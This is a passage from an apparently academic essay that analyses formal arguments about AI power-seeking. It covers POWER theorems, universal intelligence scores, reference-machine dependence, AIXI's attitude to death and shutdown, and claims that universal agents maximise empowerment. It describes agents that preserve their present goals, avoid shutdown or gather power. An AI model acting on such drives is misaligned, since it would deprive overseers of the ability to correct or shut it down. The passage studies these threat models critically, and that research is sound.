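
Two other objections in Thorstad's 2024 paper are less convincing as criticisms of the mathematics. One is that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity using simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thought. But a reward function and a set of states describe only the problem the agent faces, and any sort of thinking could produce an optimal policy for it. The other objection is that the agents lack moral understanding or motivation. The theorems do allow for agents that care about people, because some reward functions favour treating people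 well. But they don't show how likely such agents are, which depends on training.

### What random desires favour

Gallow asks what would follow if an agent's goal were chosen at random. The agent, Sia, assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. Gallow assumes that we expect no world to suit Sia better than any other, that high and low numbers are equally likely, and that knowing Sia's opinion of one world tells us nothing about its opinion of another. Sia may care about its actions as well as their results.

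If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the claim that two thirds of goals favour turning right. The house offers three complete plans, two of which begin by turning right, and Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair.

In the same way, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia sees a new prize every day for ten days. Each day it can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next one, but it must take the last prize if it gets that far. Suppose also that Sia makes a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Only one of its ten possible plans takes the first prize, and all ten are equally likely to be the best, so it waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. The analysis is more complicated for an agent that reconsiders at every step.

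Sia is also biased towards leaving less to chance. Suppose it can choose world A, choose world B, or toss a coin between worlds C and D. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, Sia will choose the coin toss about 30% of the time and A and B about 35% each. The average of two random numbers is less likely to be extreme than a single number, so the coin toss is less often the best option. Finally, Sia is biased towards keeping its present desires, because if they changed, its future self might choose something it doesn't want now.

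Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence. A new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by ending its life. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time acquiring advanced technology first.

Gallow and Turner disagree less than this suggests. If survival leaves Sia with many more plans than shutdown does, the bias towards later choices will often favour survival. Gallow allows that the two can overlap in particular decisions. But the bias comes from the structure of the decision, so we have to check that structure each time. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

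### Options that nobody can rank

Tarsney compares positions by the *lotteries* an agent could bring about from each, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, it gives the agent more power. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, if we suppose that a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

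But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the comparison may have no answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two powers. With a *veto*, it can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with a chance of 1/9. With a *boost*, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others with 1/12.

| Agent | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the boost |
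|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the boost. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose, unless we know more about how their goals arise.

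POWER can rank the two only because it starts with a particular distribution of goals. If the value of each outcome is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the veto is worth about 0.55 on average and the boost about 0.57. If we knew the agent was easy to please, the order would reverse.

These difficulties largely disappear when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then get 1. No agent that maximises expected value can do better than this, whatever its goals, and being nearly able to bring about any outcome is nearly as good. Instrumental convergence is a worse guide to agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power can rule out a quiet life. Even near-absolute power might not be worth seeking if the attempt meant giving up much of what the agent values,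 or if the agent expected to do well without it.

Tarsney doesn't claim that future AI agents will have anything like random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to justify worrying about it.

### Turner's second thoughts

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner now thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

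The theorems assume that an agent maximises the reward function it is given. In practice, reward is a signal that changes a neural network during training by strengthening whatever behaviour led to it. The trained network need not have reward as its goal or pursue it in new situations. A designer could choose a reward function whose optimal policy takes control of the house and still get a robot that has only learned to walk towards green doors.

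Turner says in his note that the work on retargetability treats reward more realistically. That work allows for training that doesn't produce optimal policies, and Turner and Tadepalli warn against assuming that trained agents maximise reward. But their argument still requires that changes to the reward function lead to suitable changes in what the trained agent does. They speculate that this holds for advanced agents, by analogy with how changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities.

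The theorems remain correct and could still apply to an agent that had acquired its own goal and planned well enough to pursue it. Their reward function would then have to represent that goal rather than the designers' training signal.

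## What a high intelligence score forces a policy to do

Turner came to doubt that training gives a network the goal its designers reward. Universal intelligence avoids this problem because it measures the reward a policy earns, whatever the policy's goal. We can therefore ask whether a policy could score highly without seeking power.

Legg and Hutter wrote in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that agents with high universal intelligence are "very powerful and adaptable". "Powerful" here means that the agents perform well, whether or not they collect resources.

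### The seed game

The best argument that policies with high intelligence scores must seek power starts from environments that reward only policies that first gather resources or keep operating. The idea comes from Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates it as the claim that a destroyed or disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call such arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical. We can use Υ to quantify them.

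Suppose an agent starts with a sack of grain. If it eats the grain, it gets a reward of 0.1 and then nothing more, whatever it does. If it plants the grain, it gets nothing at first, but it can choose what to grow each year, and good choices bring a total of 0.9. We can call this the *seed game*. A policy that always eats the grain gets 0.8 less than it could have.

How much does this lower its score? Let V*(μ) be the most that any policy can expect to earn in environment μ. If a policy could do this well in every environment, its score would be the *ideal sum*, the total of all the values 2^(−K(μ)) V*(μ). Now suppose that Υ(π) is within ε of the ideal sum. Policy π can't do better than V*(μ) anywhere, so no environment can make up for a loss in another. The weighted loss in each environment is therefore at most ε:

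2^(−K(μ)) [V*(μ) − V(π, μ)] ≤ ε

Multiplying both sides by 2^K(μ) gives a limit on the policy's shortfall in that environment:

V*(μ) − V(π, μ) ≤ ε · 2^K(μ)

In the seed game, a policy that eats the grain with probability p falls short by at least 0.8p, so the limit on the shortfall also limits p. In the table, ε is one millionth.

| Complexity of the seed game | Limit on the shortfall | Limit on the chance of eating the grain |
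|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.13% |
| 15 bits | 0.033 | 4.1% |
| 19 bits | 0.52 | 66% |
| 20 bits | 1.05 | None |
| 30 bits | 1,074 | None |

If the seed game takes 10 bits to describe, the policy has to plant the grain almost every time. From 20 bits upwards, the limit does not constrain the policy, because no shortfall can exceed 1. Halving ε extends the useful range by only one bit.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to Υ on similar grounds. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score is "almost completely determined" by those at or below 100. The 100-bit threshold can't hold for every reference machine, but on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score.

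This matters because people worry about power in a complicated world. Suppose the shortest program for a world with banks, factories and armies is 1,000 bits long. A policy could give away everything it owned in that world and lose at most 2^(−1000) from its score. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy gathers resources in complicated worlds, although a policy with such an exception would be odd, and a general method that planted the grain in simple games might well gather resources in complicated ones too.

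Even simple environments don't always reward gaining power. Legg and Hutter's playground slide has the same dynamics as the tethered state. With independent, uniform rewards, the top has slightly less POWER than the bottom, because an agent at the top has no choice about its next move. But climbing earns more than five times as much as resting, so a policy whose score is close enough to the ideal sum must keep climbing to the top, even though it has less POWER.

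### When the grain might rot

The limits in the table assume that a policy can get within one millionth of the ideal sum. No policy reaches that sum, and even the best one may not come close.

A *blight game* also begins with a sack of grain, but planted grain rots, so planting earns 0.1 and eating earns 0.9. At the start, an agent can't tell which game it is in. If both games take 10 bits, every policy loses a total of 0.8/1,024, or about 0.0008, across the two. That is almost 800 times the ε in the table. Putting this larger loss into the formula gives a limit of 0.8 for each game, which allows a policy to eat the grain every time.

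AIXI can't tell the two games apart either, so it loses just as much. If we compare policies with AIXI instead of the ideal sum, a score close to AIXI's doesn't limit a policy's shortfall in any single environment, because the policy can make up for a loss in one environment by beating AIXI in another. If the seed game and the blight game have equal weights, always planting and always eating earn the same total. Either policy could match AIXI's score while losing 0.8 in one of the games.

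Suppose the blight game takes 11 bits, so it has half the weight of the seed game, and no other environment starts with a sack of grain. Planting is now better by 0.8/1,024 − 0.8/2,048, or about 0.0004. A policy within one millionth of AIXI's score must plant at least 99.7% of the time, even in the blight game, where planting is a mistake. If the blight game took 9 bits instead, the policy would have to eat the grain nearly every time.

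A score very close to AIXI's therefore constrains a policy's choices. At any point it is reasonably likely to reach, the policy must usually take the action that yields the most reward on average across the environments consistent with what it has seen. This means gathering resources only if the gains in environments where gathering increases reward outweigh the losses in the others.

The mixed environment in Leike's thesis works like drawing one of the other environments at random. Whether high-scoring policies seek power depends on whether power increases expected reward in this mixed environment. The same is true of other measures that average performance over environments. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under some technical conditions, any such measure equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant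 factor.

Alexander's earlier paper contains a lemma that no single environment can measure intelligence if nothing in it happens by chance. Whatever an agent does in such an environment, another could blindly repeat the same actions and earn the same reward. This doesn't contradict the claim above, which relies on a lottery that may produce a sack of grain or a playground slide. A fixed list of actions won't do well there, because the best actions depend on which one appears.

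*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) offers a reason to expect power-seeking. It examines Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions, and interprets one term in Self-AIXI's formula as a bonus for reaching states with high empowerment. According to the paper, Self-AIXI often seeks power when it pursues these states, partly to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. But the paper also says that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI's policy in the limit. AIXI keeps its options open only when it expects this to increase its reward, so this argument also depends on the weights.

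### One environment can decide the score

The weights depend on the reference machine. By a standard theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by at most a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter inferred that we could simply pick a machine, though they warned that the choice could affect which of two agents scored higher.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large this effect can be. Choose any environment μ and any ε above 0. There is a reference machine on which every policy's score satisfies

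½ V(π, μ) ≤ Υ(π) < ½ V(π, μ) + ε

The proof constructs the machine so that its program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. Any other program needs n + 1 zeros in front of it. The machine can still run everything, but the zeros give every other environment a high complexity and so a low weight. With n = 20, all the others together weigh less than one millionth.

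We can use this to build two machines for the five-room house. On the *closet machine*, the chosen environment gives a total reward of 1 to a robot that turns left into the closet, and nothing to any other robot. On the *hall machine*, the chosen environment has a sign in the hall that names the workshop or the garden at random, and a robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the room named on the sign. The corridor looks the same in both environments. The scores below are correct to within one millionth.

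| Policy | Score on the closet machine | Score on the hall machine |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left into the closet | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turn right and always enter the workshop | 0 | 0.25 |
| Turn right and follow the sign | 0 | 0.5 |

With independent, uniform rewards, the closet has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall 2/3. The top scorer on the hall machine moves to the hall, and the top scorer on the closet machine moves to the closet, which has less POWER. Both machines fit Legg and Hutter's definition, so without a choice of machine, the definition doesn't imply that high scorers seek power or that they avoid it.

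The closet machine also gives nearly the top score to a robot that always turns left without looking at anything. Most people would hesitate to call that robot intelligent, and might reasonably conclude that the closet machine is a bad one. Hibbard similarly concluded that a useful measure needs some restriction on the machine.

### A threat that evidence can't remove

Each of Hibbard's machines determines what high-scoring policies do in one environment, while Leike and Hutter found machines that determine what AIXI does almost everywhere. Leike and Hutter use a *dogmatic prior*, a set of weights that can be chosen to make AIXI follow any computable policy.

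Suppose we want AIXI to do nothing. We add an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. We then give this environment a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

AIXI believes that disobeying has about a 99% chance of leading to hell, so disobeying would be worth less than 0.01 even if everything else went perfectly. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 from then on by doing nothing. It can't correct its belief about hell without disobeying, because the threatening environment looks exactly like the ordinary ones to an agent that obeys.

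Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about intelligence scores:

- However we choose the machine for the score, an AIXI built for some other machine will score almost as low as possible.
- However we choose the machine for AIXI, there is a machine for the score on which AIXI gets almost 0 while other policies get almost 1.
- For any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as AIXI does. The policy of doing nothing is their example.

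They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. A policy of gathering as many resources as possible and a policy of giving everything away can both be computable, so each comes close to the top score on some machine.

On another of Leike and Hutter's machines, every policy gets the top score, so the score can't be used to tell policies apart. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and only its first m steps count. Every program on this machine begins with a string of m bits that determines at which steps the two actions swap their effects. All strings are equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference on average. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

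Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't use weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seems like an achievement that doesn't depend on the machine.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival gets more reward than our policy in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. We can write a program for a "buddy environment" that reproduces everything up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes our policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. The same argument applies to AIXI and to a robot that always walks into the closet, so we can't infer anything about a policy's power from its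 Pareto optimality.

### Looking for a fair machine

These results depend on strange machines, so the obvious response is to exclude them. Several researchers have tried to say which machines are reasonable.

We could compare machines by how easily they can simulate each other. A machine with a strong bias might need a long program to simulate an ordinary one, or an ordinary one might need a long program to simulate it. Markus Müller tried to use these program lengths to find natural machines. He pictured machines simulating one another at random and looked for a stable long-run distribution, but none exists. We could instead pick an ordinary machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. As Leike and Hutter point out, we would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

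Judging by their own figures, this test would probably also let some bad machines through. If a dogmatic machine makes AIXI obey the dogma whenever AIXI expects to earn more than 0.001, the machine needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the ordinary machine and of the dogma. A dogma such as "do nothing" is very simple, so a limit on length would exclude complicated dogmas better than simple ones.

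Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. He also wanted the language to include numerical variables, to make the environments more like the physical world. In such a language, it would be easy to write a program where an agent builds up a stock of something and uses it later, and about as easy to write one where the stock decays or attracts thieves. Hibbard's limits make the score depend on many environments, but we can't tell from them whether building up a stock helps in most of those environments.

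Alexander and Hutter, in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a different restriction. They allow negative rewards and require every environment to have the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments change places. We can make any machine meet this requirement by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are flipped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores exactly 0, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original environment, so doing nothing can no longer get a high score.

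It doesn't stop the machine from favouring powerless states, though. Alexander and Hutter note that one environment and its mirror image can dominate the score. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.01 and then has to choose between two closets and a hall. The left closet gives a reward of 0.9, the right closet gives −0.9 and the hall gives 0. In the mirror image every reward has the opposite sign, so the robot starts with −0.01 and should enter the right closet. The best policy uses the first reward to decide which closet to enter. It responds to rewards as an intelligent policy should, but it never chooses the hall, even if several rooms lie beyond it.

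In research on prediction, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a single machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their favourite languages and use interpreters to translate them. Averaging over many machines, which might seem fairer, still requires weights for the machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes that a class of machines with good properties for prediction could not allow arbitrary weights.

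Agreeing on a machine would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't remove the machine's bias. If everyone used the closet machine, they would all get the same scores, and those scores would favour the closet. The choice of machine matters less for prediction, because a predictor sees what happens next whatever it guessed and can correct a bad starting assumption. An agent doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it may never correct one.

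Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory. They also consider counting only tasks of current or future human interest. That strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention just giving such tasks more weight. This might well strengthen the link between intelligence and power, since many things people want done take money, equipment or cooperation, but the link would come from our choice of tasks.

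Cole Wyeth defends the theory in *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. He finds Leike and Hutter's result natural and doesn't see it as an obstacle. An idea can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so any choice of machine builds in some knowledge. If exploring is too dangerous under AIXI's prior, staying put is reasonable. We could correct AIXI's mistakes by showing it suitable data, instead of leaving it to find out for itself.

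This is a fair defence of AIXI, but it doesn't show that high scorers must seek power. On Wyeth's account, an AIXI that avoids resources because it expects punishment is reasoning well from a bad starting point. So how well an agent reasons is separate from whether it expects power to bring reward. Alexander and Hutter go further and suggest that dependence on the machine may be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, we could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. We could measure intelligence at gathering power, or at living without it, in the same way.

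### Taylor's definition

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed a measure that avoids this difficulty by defining an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy and other resources.

Taylor objects to judging every agent by the same reward. If one system wants to make paperclips and another wants to make staples, it would be silly to call the first stupid because it makes few staples. Legg and Hutter's measure does something similar to any agent that is good at pursuing a goal other than reward, so a misaligned system could be extremely capable and still get a low score. Taylor wants a measure that recognises such a system's abilities, and points out that the paperclip maker and the staple maker would both be good at harnessing energy, perhaps even from stars.

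As a partial solution to the same problem, Alexander and Hutter suggest that we could ignore the sign of the score, so that an agent which reliably earned punishments would count as highly intelligent. Similarly, someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test probably knows the right ones. But this wouldn't help the paperclip maker if it ignored rewards altogether, because its score on a symmetric machine would be 0.

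Like Legg and Hutter, Taylor would judge an agent by how well it tends to do across a range of situations, so a good strategy that happened to fail would still count. This also deals with MichaelA's billion-dollar example, as long as every agent faces the same range of starting fortunes. Taylor would then look for other differences between equally intelligent agents. Paperclip and staple makers would differ mainly in what they eventually produced, which is roughly what we mean by their goals.

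As a result, intelligence and goals are no longer fully independent. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score badly however cleverly it pursued that goal. So would a very impatient agent that never took the time to gather resources. Taylor accepts such cases, and thinks some goals might even make an agent unusually intelligent. For example, suppose some agents wrongly believe in Newtonian physics, and one of them likes arrangements of matter that happen to be working quantum computers. That agent would gain abilities the others lacked, without knowing why.

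One critic replied that Taylor had found something to measure or prove theorems about, but not a definition of intelligence. The critic argued that Omohundro's drives make sense in games with many turns, where an agent can use what it gains in one turn during the next, but that intelligence should apply to any game, including one with a single turn. Taylor answered that games with many turns matter more for AI risk, but granted that solving a maths problem might take only one turn. A system that proved a hard theorem and then stopped would get little credit for it under Taylor's definition, because it would have gathered nothing.

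Another reply proposed measuring how many different goals an agent can steer towards. Taylor thought this was close, but wondered whether a paperclip maker can be said to steer towards a world with few paperclips. Perhaps the part of it that makes plans could, if we gave it a different goal. Daniel Filan's Atari program raises much the same difficulty.

Taylor offered this as a rough definition, and using it would require a list of convergent goals. The *Instrumental convergence* entry on Arbital, an online reference site, suggests a semi-formal test: a strategy is convergent if it seems that an agent would adopt it for at least 90% of the goals in a suitable set. The entry describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary. We would also have to choose the set of goals, which is also a problem for POWER, and decide how much survival should count compared with money or energy.

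We can't get a version of Taylor's measure simply by scoring a policy by the POWER of the states it reaches. In the house with a lounge, a robot that took the detour through the lounge on its way to the workshop would score higher than one that went straight through the hall. If we measured POWER only at the end, both robots would score the same, because both would be locked in the workshop.

Under Taylor's definition, intelligent agents tend to gain power, but only because the definition measures intelligence by the power an agent gains. We would still need to find out whether agents that are good at proving theorems, writing programs or earning reward also score highly.

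## How the highest-scoring agent treats death and control

Survival would obviously belong on any list of Taylor's convergent goals. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also counts self-preservation among the traits of intelligence, and expects most of these traits to emerge in any agent that does well across a large range of environments. AIXI is a natural test case because it has the highest universal intelligence on its own reference machine. Nobody can run it, but researchers have proved theorems about when such an agent avoids death and have argued about whether it seeks control.

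### Death as missing probability

AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards. Some of these programs get stuck after a certain history, running forever without producing another observation. AIXI can't exclude these programs in advance, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will get stuck. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete set of probabilities a *semimeasure*.

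If a program gives a 60% chance that a light comes on next and a 30% chance that it stays off, 10% is missing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 10% as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it sees and does nothing more. This fits the formalism because a policy chooses each action from a history that ends with an observation, so it can't choose another action if the next observation never arrives.

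Death in this sense has a value of zero. If the agent's future is worth 0.5 whether or not the light comes on, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the missing 10% adds nothing. The total would be the same if the agent had a 10% chance of entering a state that it could never leave and that always gave zero reward. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value whether we treat death as missing probability or as such a state. An agent can therefore take death into account even if nothing in its program represents death.

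### Moving the zero point

In the five-room house, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower the value of every policy by 10 at γ = 0.9, so the best route would stay the same. If the agent can die, the best route may change, because the reward for death stays at 0 when all the others fall by 1.

Suppose an agent can either do a dull job forever, for a reward of 0.2 per step, or press a button that kills it. The table shows the average reward per step for each choice.

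| Rewards | Keep working | Press the button | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Keep working |
| The same rewards minus 1 | −0.8 | 0 | Press the button |
| The same rewards minus 1, with death also lowered by 1 | −0.8 | −1 | Keep working |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. If rewards are between −1 and 0, even doing the job as well as possible is only as good as dying. In the last row, the designers have added death to the model as an ordinary state, so its reward shifts with the other rewards and the shift doesn't change the agent's choice.

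Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take an action that is certain to kill it immediately if some other action has a positive value. If rewards are always negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. They conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself.

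An agent that maximizes non-negative rewards values survival only for the reward it expects to collect later, so it can still choose to risk death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but half the time it kills the agent before the reward arrives. If the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if the risky action gave 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would take it every time.

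Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so their measure is biased towards staying alive. A policy that gets itself switched off collects no further reward, and it could not have collected less by continuing to run.

This bias has a different source from Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown, which treats the reward for shutdown as one more random draw. If the closet in the five-room house stands for shutdown and its reward is drawn like the others, it is the best of the three final rooms for a third of goals. If we instead fix its reward at 0 and draw the others between 0 and 1, it is the best for practically no goals, and if we fix it at 1, it is the best for practically all of them. AIXI's aversion to certain death is therefore stronger than the count of relabelled goals would predict, but it depends on a convention about where the reward scale begins.

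Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of the measure, which allows negative rewards, would remove much of this bias. For every environment where a dull job gives 0.2 per step, there is an equally weighted mirror image where it gives −0.2. Once a high-scoring policy has learned which environment it is in, it should keep working if the job's reward is positive and press the button if it is negative.

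Staying alive is different from having power. A robot locked in a closet where it gets a reward of 0.2 per step will avoid the button, even though this is the only choice it will ever have. An agent that wanted to die but had no way to do so might have to gain some power first.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could act as a tripwire. An agent designed to seek death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. The designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden action that a clever agent might get around. But the researchers acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

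### Surviving makes AIXI more confident

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying. But it never experiences its own death, which biases the evidence.

Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent at each step. AIXI also considers a safe environment that is otherwise the same, and initially gives the two equal weight, so it estimates a 5% chance of dying at the next step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. The estimate falls to 2.6% after ten steps and about 0.05% after 50, although the true chance is still 10%.

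Martin and colleagues prove that the weight AIXI gives a dangerous environment can never rise relative to the weight it gives the safe counterpart. They also prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero on the path it actually follows. AIXI can't correct this overconfidence, because the only event that could do so is its own death, which it can't learn from.

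The theorem doesn't make AIXI reckless about everything. In another of their examples, one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets any evidence that jumping is safe. It may go on believing that jumping would kill it, while being sure that it will live forever if it stays away from the edge.

This complicates the usual argument that intelligent agents will gather power to protect themselves. An AIXI that has survived for a long time may see little need for protection on its present course, and would not give up much reward to get it. It would still refuse to press a button it expected to be fatal.

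All of this depends on treating missing probability as death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops making predictions may be a defective hypothesis, in which case its stopping is no evidence about what will happen next. One remedy is to ignore such programs at each step and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. No probability is then missing, and death can appear in the model only as an ordinary state.

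They also explore treating the missing probability as complete ignorance. Instead of a single probability for each future, the agent has a family of distributions that share out the missing probability in every possible way. The Choquet integral then gives, in effect, the expected reward under the least favourable member of the family. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the least favourable future gives 0 for ever, so the agent behaves as if the missing probability were death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, that future gives −1 for ever. In the earlier example, an agent using this rule would keep working whichever scale we chose, so moving the zero point would no longer make it suicidal. Its caution would come from pessimism about what it can't predict.

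### From a penalty to empowerment

If AIXI avoids death because it would lose reward, its reason is instrumental. Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents also have an intrinsic reason to seek power. Their argument is about Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions.

1. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of policies it might be following, written ζ, and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between this mixture and the optimal policy π*. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive otherwise.
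2. Calculating a state's empowerment requires working backwards from an outcome to the actions that probably led to it. This is often too hard to do exactly, so researchers use an approximate guess, which gives *variational empowerment*. It equals the information the actions really carry about the outcome, minus a penalty for errors in the guess.
3. Hayashi and Takahashi let π* play the part of the exact backward inference and ζ the part of the guess. The penalty in Self-AIXI then has the same form as the penalty in variational empowerment.
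4. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the penalty vanishes. They conclude that the agent has maximised variational empowerment, and that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to resemble, maximises empowerment too.

The researchers' LessWrong summary of *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* makes the stronger claim that agents like AIXI "unavoidably" seek power as a by-product of maximising reward. They add that an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity might try to get more laboratory equipment and computing power. That seems plausible, but the ordinary instrumental argument already explains it, since both would help it learn more.

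### What a vanishing penalty means

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a better guess about a state's empowerment doesn't move the agent to a state with more of it. Suppose a robot in the hall of the house tosses a coin to choose between the workshop and the garden. An observer sees where it ends up and guesses which door it took. The robot's choice carries 1 bit of information, because its location reveals the door. If the observer is badly calibrated and gives the right door a probability of only 80%, the penalty is 0.32 bits.

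Suppose a robot in the closet presses one of two buttons at random, and neither button does anything. Its choice carries no information. An observer who always gives the first button a probability of 80%, when the correct probability is 50%, is also penalized 0.32 bits.

| Room | Variational empowerment at first | After the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| Closet | −0.32 bits | 0 bits |

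Learning raises variational empowerment by the same amount in both rooms. The robot in the closet now has the highest value possible there, which is zero. The formula maximises over guesses in a fixed state, whereas seeking power would mean choosing actions that lead to different states.

Using the optimal policy in the formula also causes a problem. When a robot always takes the workshop door, we know its action before we see the result, so we learn nothing new about the action from the result. The mutual information between the two is 0 bits, even in the hall. AIXI can always choose a single best action, so the mutual information between its actions and their results can be 0 bits in every state, however many options it has there.

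The hall's empowerment is still 1 bit, because empowerment is a capacity and doesn't depend on what the agent does. To use the full bit, a robot in the hall would have to choose its action by tossing a coin. If only the workshop gave a reward, this would halve the robot's expected reward from 9 to 4.5 at γ = 0.9. The behaviour that makes an agent's actions most informative can therefore be quite different from the behaviour that earns the most reward.

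Hayashi and Takahashi also write AIXI's choice as a *softmax*, a rule that gives every action some probability and favours the better ones. Actions chosen this way can carry information, but the substitution in step 3 removes it when the agent looks only one step ahead. Working backwards should take account of what happened after the action. If the robot is in the workshop, it must have taken the workshop door. But the policy's probabilities depend only on what happened before the action, so for the coin-tossing robot they are still 50% for each door, and the calculated information is zero.

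A variation on the house satisfies the conditions of the argument but contradicts its conclusion. Suppose only the closet gives a reward, and someone carries the robot back to the corridor every morning. Self-AIXI learns to turn left into the closet, its predictions of its own actions become accurate, and the penalty vanishes. It then spends each day in the closet, where nothing it does makes any difference.

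Two points in the paper weaken the case for an intrinsic drive. First, setting the penalty's strength to zero gives the original Self-AIXI, which still converges to AIXI's performance. Second, according to the appendix, when the optimal policy always takes one particular action, the penalty may be the same for every action, in which case it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

Hayashi and Takahashi posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it the following month. In slides from May 2025, Hayashi (2025) went further, claiming that an agent can't reach AIXI without maximising empowerment and that developers of general AI therefore face a dilemma. But an agent doesn't need the penalty to reach AIXI if the original Self-AIXI converges without it.

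The paper's example of intrinsic power-seeking is an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. Hayashi and Takahashi expect an agent that maximises only reward to be indifferent, and one that seeks empowerment to prefer the region with more control because it might discover useful strategies there. But AIXI also considers later rewards, so it would already prefer that region if it expected such discoveries to increase them. If designers gave an agent a separate bonus for empowerment, the bonus might make it seek control for its own sake.

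### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

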